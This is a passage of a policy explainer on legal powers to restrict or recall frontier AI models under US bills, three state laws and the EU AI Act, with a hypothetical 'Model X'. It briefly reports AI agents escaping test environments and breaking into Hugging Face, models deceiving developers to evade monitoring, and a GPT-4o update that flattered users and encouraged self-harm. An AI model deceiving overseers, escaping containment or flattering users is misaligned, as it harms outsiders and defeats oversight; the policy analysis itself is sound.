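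| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Latest decision, if the secretary received the request on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order expires, unless it has lapsed earlier or a final order has replaced it |
| 90 days after a final order | The final order expires, unless the secretary renews it on new findings |

Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except for claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. A shutdown as short as June's, which lasted less than three weeks, could therefore end before any court considered whether the evidence justified it. But the secretary would have to give reasons for an order and state what would end it, and Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic did neither. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

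The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat the June letter but might not prevent it, because Commerce could again cite the risk of military-intelligence use instead.

Several other proposals would allow the government to stop a model or ban one outright:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order an emergency shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobedience (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*).
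- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, according to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. It would also permanently ban superintelligence.
- The SAFE AI Act, so far only an outline by three House members, would include emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).
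- A draft bill by Anthropic would require Commerce to ask a federal judge to halt a model and would bar other agencies from suspending it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan is now reworking the bill and may proceed without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto on their own.

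### Would a federal law override the states?

Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt through the annual defence bill also failed (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. The order puts pressure on states but can't repeal their laws.

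The current bills differ in how far they would override state AI laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws, and the SAFE AI outline would let states adopt stronger protections. A Senate draft reported in September combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

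### Should the government have a recall power?

Democrat Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Republican Nathaniel Moran, argues the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*). Sara Jacobs, one of the House members behind the SAFE AI outline, objects to companies writing their own rules while their models hack other businesses. Some support comes from the industry. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

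The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments and presents advanced AI as a competition with China, according to Landes. On that view, a recall power could slow American developers while foreign ones carried on. This is a serious objection to a power that officials would use often, but a much weaker one to an emergency power with a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

I worry more about abuse. In the California case, a court found that the government had used a national security power to punish a developer for its speech. A vague recall power would give officials another way to do that, and even a short shutdown could badly damage a company. That is a reason to support Anthropic's proposal to involve a judge first, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in making shutdowns harder. Involving a judge needn't take long, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining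 orders within hours.

The Commerce Department got two models shut down in June even though the US has no recall law. A narrow recall law that required written reasons, an expiry date and quick court review would protect developers better than the present arrangement, provided it also stopped the government from using other powers to get the same result.

But a narrow law might still come too late for a model like Model X. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weak safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. A 55% score on a hacking test would probably not justify an emergency order by itself, but it would be a good reason to require better safeguards.

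## What US state laws require after a model is released

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. The three laws share most of their wording and require developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. None of them gives officials the power to order a dangerous model off the market.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its main duties start a year later. It passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

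### Which developers and models the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. New York and Illinois use the same number. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer can push a model over the threshold after release. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations isn't covered, but another 2 × 10^25 operations of training would bring it to 1.1 × 10^26.

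Unlike the European Commission, no state authority can designate a smaller model because it has turned out to be dangerous. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. New York first defined this group by computing power, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that switching to revenue made the group smaller.

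Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about their models, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, so a start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue has these duties but faces no fine under these laws for breaching them.

### What a developer must review or publish again

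A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models against them, adds safeguards and responds to incidents. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that California's law doesn't define that phrase, and neither do the other two laws.

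These deadlines apply only to the framework. None of the three laws sets an interval for retesting a released model or expressly requires a developer to correct a published test result that has become wrong. Each law does require a developer to comply with its own framework, so under these laws a developer has to retest a released model only if its framework promises that, for example every six months.

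Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer explains in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. New York could become stricter on this point because the new office that will oversee its law can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

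If a customer's new agent tool or a larger token budget reveals that a model can do more than its developer reported, the developer doesn't have to issue a new report, because it hasn't released a new or modified model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the same discovery can require a full reassessment.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
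| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Regular review | Framework, yearly | Framework, yearly | Framework, yearly, plus an annual outside audit |
| Materially changed framework | Publish within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Substantially modified model | New report by the time of release | Same | Same |
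| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incident with imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Power to order a dangerous model restricted or withdrawn | None | None | None |
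| Injunctions under the act | Only for whistleblowers | None expressly | None expressly |

The start date for transparency reports in Illinois is unclear. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a 2028 date for frameworks and audits but no separate date for these reports, which suggests that they are due from January 2027. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for the reports too. That reading makes some sense for large developers, whose reports must summarise assessments made under a framework they don't need to have until 2028. The difference matters little in practice, because large developers must already publish nearly the same report for California.

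### What counts as an incident

All three laws define a "critical safety incident" as one of the following:

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

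Only the last kind of incident requires no harm. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have counted only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls. Exploiting a software flaw to leave a test environment may not count as deception.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" is also narrow. As in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, it means a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, to which the model contributes in a listed way. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". A cyberattack on a hospital may therefore fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directs the model, however capable the model is.

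The reporting periods also start at different times. California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and Illinois uses much the same test. A developer that spends a week confirming its suspicions could meet California's deadline and miss the other two. Individual reports are exempt from public records laws, but each state will publish anonymised totals, beginning with California in January 2027.

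A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. An attorney general could seek more by counting several violations, but the fines are small compared with the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover.

New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement contains names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but nothing about what the model can do. In Illinois, failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

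### Outside audits in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

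The audit covers compliance, so an auditor could report that a developer had ignored its own promise to retest a model. But a developer with a lenient framework could pass while selling a dangerous model. The required assessment of internal controls may still be useful, because it covers whether the responsible senior staff have enough authority to do their job.

DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has told officials to study independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check developers' safety work. In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on outside checking, SB 813 and AB 1405, whose final text may differ from the earlier versions described here. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors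 to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

As written in 2025, both bills mainly regulate the people who check models. They add no deadline for a developer to reassess a released model and no power to withdraw one. A certifier could presumably revoke its approval if a model proved more dangerous than expected. The developer would then lose a legal advantage but could keep selling the model.

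### Two stronger provisions that didn't survive

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, the developer had to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning to stop the training and every copy and derivative of the model under its control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

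SB 1047 would not have let an official shut down a model directly, but the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking the law and asked the court for an injunction as well as penalties. The court could have enforced the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Because the bill also required developers to be able to shut down their models, a developer couldn't easily have argued that doing so was impossible.

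Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. He then convened a group of experts, whose report led to SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

The original version of New York's RAISE Act would similarly have barred developers from releasing a model they had determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

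Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment that made those changes. It repealed the whole article and replaced it with a text close to California's, which has no bar on release and sets maximum penalties at a tenth of the original ones.

Two traces of the bar remain. In its findings, the legislature states that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but a finding creates no duty. The law does require developers to comply with their own frameworks, so each developer sets its own legal limit. If a developer promises not to release a model above a certain threshold and then does so, the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

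There was some justification for removing the bar on deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk". The term is vague, and developers would have had to predict how a judge might apply it. The bar also concerned deployment, so in a case like Model X, the hypothetical hosted model, a court would first have had to decide whether continuing to serve existing customers counted as deployment. But the bar was the only clause in the New York law that directly required a developer to keep a model off the market because of a bad test result. A clearer definition would have addressed the vagueness without removing that duty.

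### Could an attorney general still get a court order?

Each of the three acts provides that its duties add to those under other state law and don't limit existing remedies. Attorneys general could therefore also use general business law, unless Congress overrides state law.

In California, the most promising route is the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts treat a breach of another statute as "unlawful", so the Attorney General could argue that a developer that ignores its framework breaks both SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law. If the framework promised to suspend the model in the circumstances at issue, the court could order the developer to do so. The Attorney General might also be able to use the Unfair Competition Law against smaller developers, which SB 53 doesn't fine.

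A developer would have a fairly weak objection to such an order. It would argue that the legislature chose a capped penalty for breaches of SB 53 and gave injunctions only to whistleblowers, but the clause that preserves existing remedies undercuts that argument. The bigger limitation is that the order would enforce only the developer's own promises. New York's Attorney General has a similar power to seek orders against repeated or persistent illegality in business.

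A deception claim under state law, like one under the FTC Act, is a weak way to get a model withdrawn, because the developer could comply by changing its advertising. A court would need more to order withdrawal, such as proof that no warning could make the model safe to sell.

Attorneys general have begun to use consumer law against chatbot companies. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI. The complaint alleged that the company had exposed children to sexual content and encouragement to harm themselves, and it asked the court to make the company change its practices. No court appears to have ordered a general-purpose model off the market in such a case.

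The Kentucky case also involves the company's own users. If criminals used Model X to break into a hospital, the victims wouldn't be the provider's customers, and the provider would blame the criminals. New York's act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

Public nuisance law covers harm to the public at large, so it fits hacking better in principle. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it while knowing the danger. But the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against gun makers in *City of Chicago v. Beretta* (2004), and a New York appeals court had rejected a similar one a year earlier. Both cases concerned lawful products that criminals misused. An attorney general could argue that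 a hosted model is different because its provider, unlike a gun maker, keeps control after the sale and can add a filter at any time. That is a good argument for ordering the provider to add a filter, but it is less certain to justify a shutdown.

### Model X: the first 30 days

Suppose Model X was trained with more than 10^26 operations, its provider is a large developer, and the model's transparency report repeats the 40% hacking score from its EU Model Report. After the model scores 55% in the test on 1 July 2027, the provider concludes that the model could now carry out a major cyberattack on its own, so the risk counts as catastrophic.

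In California, the provider must do whatever its framework requires after such a result. If it has promised to add safeguards within two weeks, it has until 15 July. It also can't repeat the old score in a way that misleads people about the risk. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which covers the original report but wouldn't cover a sales brochure printed on 10 July. If the provider uses Model X internally and assesses the risk of that use, it must send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, so one won't necessarily be due in July.

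**New York** imposes the same duties, except that the summary goes to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The provider doesn't have to renew its disclosure statement, because the statement doesn't include the score.

**Illinois** doesn't require providers to have and follow a framework, or to be audited, until January 2028. In July 2027, the provider mainly has to avoid misleading statements. In July 2028, it would have the same framework duties as in the other states, but the auditor might not examine its response until months after the discovery.

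The provider's own response can create further deadlines. If it materially changes its framework on 10 July, California and New York require it to publish the change by 9 August. If it retrains Model X to refuse hacking requests and releases the retrained version on 20 July, it probably has to publish a new transparency report that day. Adding a separate filter instead may not count as a substantial modification of the model.

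The discovery alone isn't an incident in any of the three states. But if the provider learns on 10 July that Model X has also deceived it to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk, the provider must report this by 13 July in New York and Illinois and by 25 July in California.

Without such an incident, a provider that left Model X and its framework unchanged could go until 31 July without telling any state about the 55% score, unless its framework or an internal-use summary required it. An employee who assesses these risks could tell the Attorney General instead. California and Illinois protect that employee from retaliation if he or she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, but New York's act has no whistleblower section.

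## Carrying out a restriction or recall

In the Model X example, the Commission asked the provider on 29 November 2027 to limit the model to vetted security firms in the EU by 10 December. To comply, the provider must work out within 11 days which customers qualify, shut out the rest and warn the businesses that depend on the model. It must also get any cloud company that runs a copy to do the same. The AI Act doesn't explain how to do any of this.

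*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is the most detailed published guide to the ways a developer can restrict a model after release. It was written when GPT-4 was among the leading models and is now mainly of historical interest. It leaves out open-weight models because most of the measures can't be enforced on them.

### Restricting a hosted model

| Step | What it achieves | Main cost | Main way it fails |
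|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off or cap one function | Makes a particular misuse slower or harder | Honest customers lose the function too | Users replace the function with their own software |
| Tighten safeguards | Blocks dangerous requests and leaves the rest | The model refuses some harmless requests | Someone finds a new jailbreak |
| Admit only vetted users | Keeps the model available to those who need it most | Everyone else loses access | Weak identity checks or stolen accounts |
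| Block a country | Ends most ordinary use there | Lawful users there lose the service | Users disguise their location |
| Return to an older model | Removes a flaw that came with an update | Customers lose the improvements | The older model has the same flaw |
| Shut the model down | Ends outside use | Products built on the model stop working | A partner's copy stays online |

A cap would suit Model X because its score rose when another company's tool split tasks among several copies of the model. The provider can't withdraw that tool, but it can limit how many requests one customer runs at once. AISI's results suggest that a limit on tokens could help too, since models solved some hacking tasks only when they could use many tokens.

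Strict safeguards can hamper legitimate users. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the guardrails on American models hindered Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents in July 2026, so the company used a Chinese open model instead. Filters can't easily tell an attacker from a defender, because both may ask the same technical question. Retraining the model has a different weakness, because the usual method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them, as O'Brien and colleagues point out.

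Vetting users avoids the filter's problem, but the provider has to know who they are. Paying customers are fairly easy to identify, but people who use a product built by one of those customers are much harder, so the provider may need each business to check its own users and share the results. Anthropic shut Fable 5 down for everyone in June 2026 because it couldn't check users' nationality. Even good checks may not be enough for a model with strong hacking skills. In one scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a company decides against keeping the model available to vetted customers because attackers could break into their accounts.

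Blocking users in a country can satisfy an order without removing the danger. If Model X's provider refused all EU customers, a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon. A block works better for a privacy order such as Italy's against ChatGPT in 2023, because it stops the service from collecting most local users' data.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and restored the previous version. Outside evaluators had found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Restoring the previous version worked because the update had introduced the flaw. Model X's provider would first have to test the older version with the new tool, since the tool might make that version more capable too.

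A provider can also use an older model for certain topics only. Fable 5 passed questions about biology to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Tyler Cowen, in *A Dangerous Turn in AI Regulation*. (Cowen, an economist, advises Anthropic.)

A full shutdown is easiest soon after release, before many products depend on the model. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. Model X would have been on the market for nine months. If an emergency service relied on it, people could die as a result of a sudden shutdown. *Deployment Corrections* therefore recommends agreeing on a fallback with such customers in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

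Someone must also have the authority to act at any hour. In another of its scenarios, the head of the night shift shuts a model down while the chief executive is asleep. OpenAI says it has formal response plans with escalation thresholds and on-call staff, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

### Customers, cloud partners and fine-tuned versions

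The AI Act doesn't expressly require a provider to warn customers before it restricts a model. Article 20 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers when they correct, withdraw or recall a system, but it doesn't cover models. The closest duty for models is in Article 53, which requires providers to keep their information for downstream companies up to date. That probably includes telling them that a function has been removed, but the article sets no notice period.

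O'Brien and colleagues suggest contacting safety-critical customers first and explaining what they can use instead. An email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers. A business that has built a product on the model usually has to tell its own users, because the developer has no contact with them.

Contracts can discourage a provider from restricting or recalling a model. If the provider has promised a business that the model will be available for a minimum share of the time, it may owe compensation for switching the model off. It can avoid this with a clause that permits emergency restrictions and exempts them from the promise. Without such a clause, a provider obeying an official order probably has a better excuse for breaking the promise than one acting on its own test results.

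Some cloud companies run a developer's model on their own servers, so the developer may not be able to switch off every copy itself. The developer needs a record of who holds the weights and where each copy runs, and a contract that obliges the cloud company to stop running the model on request. The contract is especially important because Article 93 gives the Commission no power over the cloud company. There appears to be little public information on how quickly current contracts require cloud companies to act.

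When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the new version normally stays on the provider's servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the provider can detect harmful fine-tuning through its own service and revoke the resulting model. But when the provider restricts a model, it must also restrict every fine-tuned version, or customers could keep using the dangerous capability through those versions.

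Going back to an older model is also harder for customers who have fine-tuned the current one, because fine-tuning adjusts one particular set of weights and they would normally have to repeat the training on the older model. The provider also can't recall what the model has already produced, such as attack code or text that someone has used to train another model.

### Why nobody can call back open weights

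OpenAI could undo its update to GPT-4o, but it couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, because each downloaded copy works without any connection to OpenAI. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month.

People also start modifying an open model almost immediately. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) tracked the benchmark scores of fine-tuned versions of several models. The small version of Meta's Llama 3 improved by more than 10% within days of its release, and for open models in general, most of the gains came within about a month. Model X's provider discovered the 55% score four months after release. If its weights had been open, other people would probably have made their most useful modifications long before then.

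The number of derivatives varies widely from model to model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, gives the example of an IBM model with 18 direct derivatives, of which five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were compressed copies. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned versions. An unusually capable model is likely to be popular, so it could have far more derivatives than IBM's.

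Some derivatives lack the original safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face. Others had repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times, so copies would remain available if the source disappeared. ThreatDown, a security company, counted more than 6,000 models that publishers had labelled as lacking safeguards, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. The number of new ones rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026.

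The figure of 22 million is not a count of users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) warn in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that automated software inflates raw download counts by repeatedly loading models that nobody uses. The number of new models each month is better evidence of growth, although it depends on publishers labelling their models.

### What remains possible after weights are public

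The developer can remove its official download and ask hosting sites to delist other copies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, delisting is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but determined ones can still find copies elsewhere.

Removing only the official copy of a model may achieve little, because many people download copies from other accounts. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, a community group that repackages other developers' models, had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's official account. A request to delist a model should therefore also cover repackaged copies and fine-tuned versions.

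Finding all of a model's derivatives is difficult because publishers label them inconsistently. Developers can hide a watermark or other identifying signal in the weights to help trace copies, but people can remove it with some effort, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework, written jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models, identifies hosting platforms and the companies that deploy a model as the main remaining points of control.

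The developer can also publish a corrected model and urge people to switch, but it can't force them to. If the model is dangerous because of what it can do, a safer replacement doesn't help against criminals, who will keep the old one.

Licences can bind commercial users to some extent. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, whose copyright licence is expressly irrevocable, so OpenAI couldn't revoke it even if the model proved dangerous. A stricter licence can ban harmful uses and let the developer end the licence if a user breaches it. But Tse and colleagues report that use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version of the model.

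Regulators may have more success with companies that run open models for others. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many businesses will rent access instead of running their own copy. An authority could act against a rented service under the laws that apply to it, for example through a UK access restriction order if the Online Safety Act covers it. This wouldn't affect private copies, but it could cut off many users who would never set up their own.

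### Can the developer keep using a withdrawn model?

Withdrawing a model from the market doesn't by itself stop its developer from running it. *Deployment Corrections* treats removing a model from the market, cutting the power and deleting the model as separate steps. After a model is removed from the market, the developer's staff could still use it to write software or generate training data for its successor.

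The Commission's power to restrict a model under Article 93 concerns supply on the EU market. The Commission could try to reach some internal use through its broad view of what counts as placing a model on the market. After an evaluation, it could also request mitigation measures, which the article doesn't limit to supply. For signatories, the Code's commitment on unacceptable risks covers development and use as well as supply.

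The gap matters because a model can harm outsiders without being on sale. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests. Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

Cancelling a release doesn't have to end development either. OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 but planned to continue training once it had improved its safeguards, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). These safeguards include live monitoring and test environments strong enough to contain its models. Florida's attorney general has sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. Unlike a market withdrawal,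 such an order would restrict development.

A complete ban on internal use would often be a mistake, because engineers may need to run the model to find and repair the flaw. An order could allow tests in an isolated environment but forbid everyday use, especially by agents with internet access. Authorities would need to inspect the developer's systems or records to check compliance, because customers would not notice a breach.

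### Acting before release or releasing in stages

If nobody can recall open weights, a regulator's best chance to prevent harm is before their release. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China already requires providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment before deployment. The criteria include upholding "core socialist values", avoiding discrimination and being reliable. How useful such checks are depends on what they test for, and a model could meet these criteria and still be dangerously good at hacking.

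Developers can also add protection at this stage that is harder to remove later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The paper reports that this filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. It's uncertain whether the method would work for Model X, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge about hacking.

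Checks before release can miss abilities that appear only with better tools or larger token budgets, which is the main objection to relying on them. Releasing a model in stages gives testers more time while the developer can still correct mistakes. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in 2026. By its own account, it had vetted security partners test the model first, then offered hosted access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, it could have limited or closed access.

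However, staged access delays researchers who need the weights and defenders who can't rely on hosted models. It helps only if someone keeps testing the model during the hosted period, and no one can recall the model once the developer publishes the weights.

A sensible compromise would be to require that the most capable models be hosted for a minimum period and then retested before developers publish the weights. Regulators wouldn't have to predict every future use and could focus their strictest checks on publication, which nobody can reverse. The AI Act contains no such general requirement, although the Code mentions withholding weights at first as a possible safeguard. For a hosted model already on the EU market, the Commission could arguably use Article 93 to request that the provider not publish the weights, if it could show that this was necessary and appropriate.
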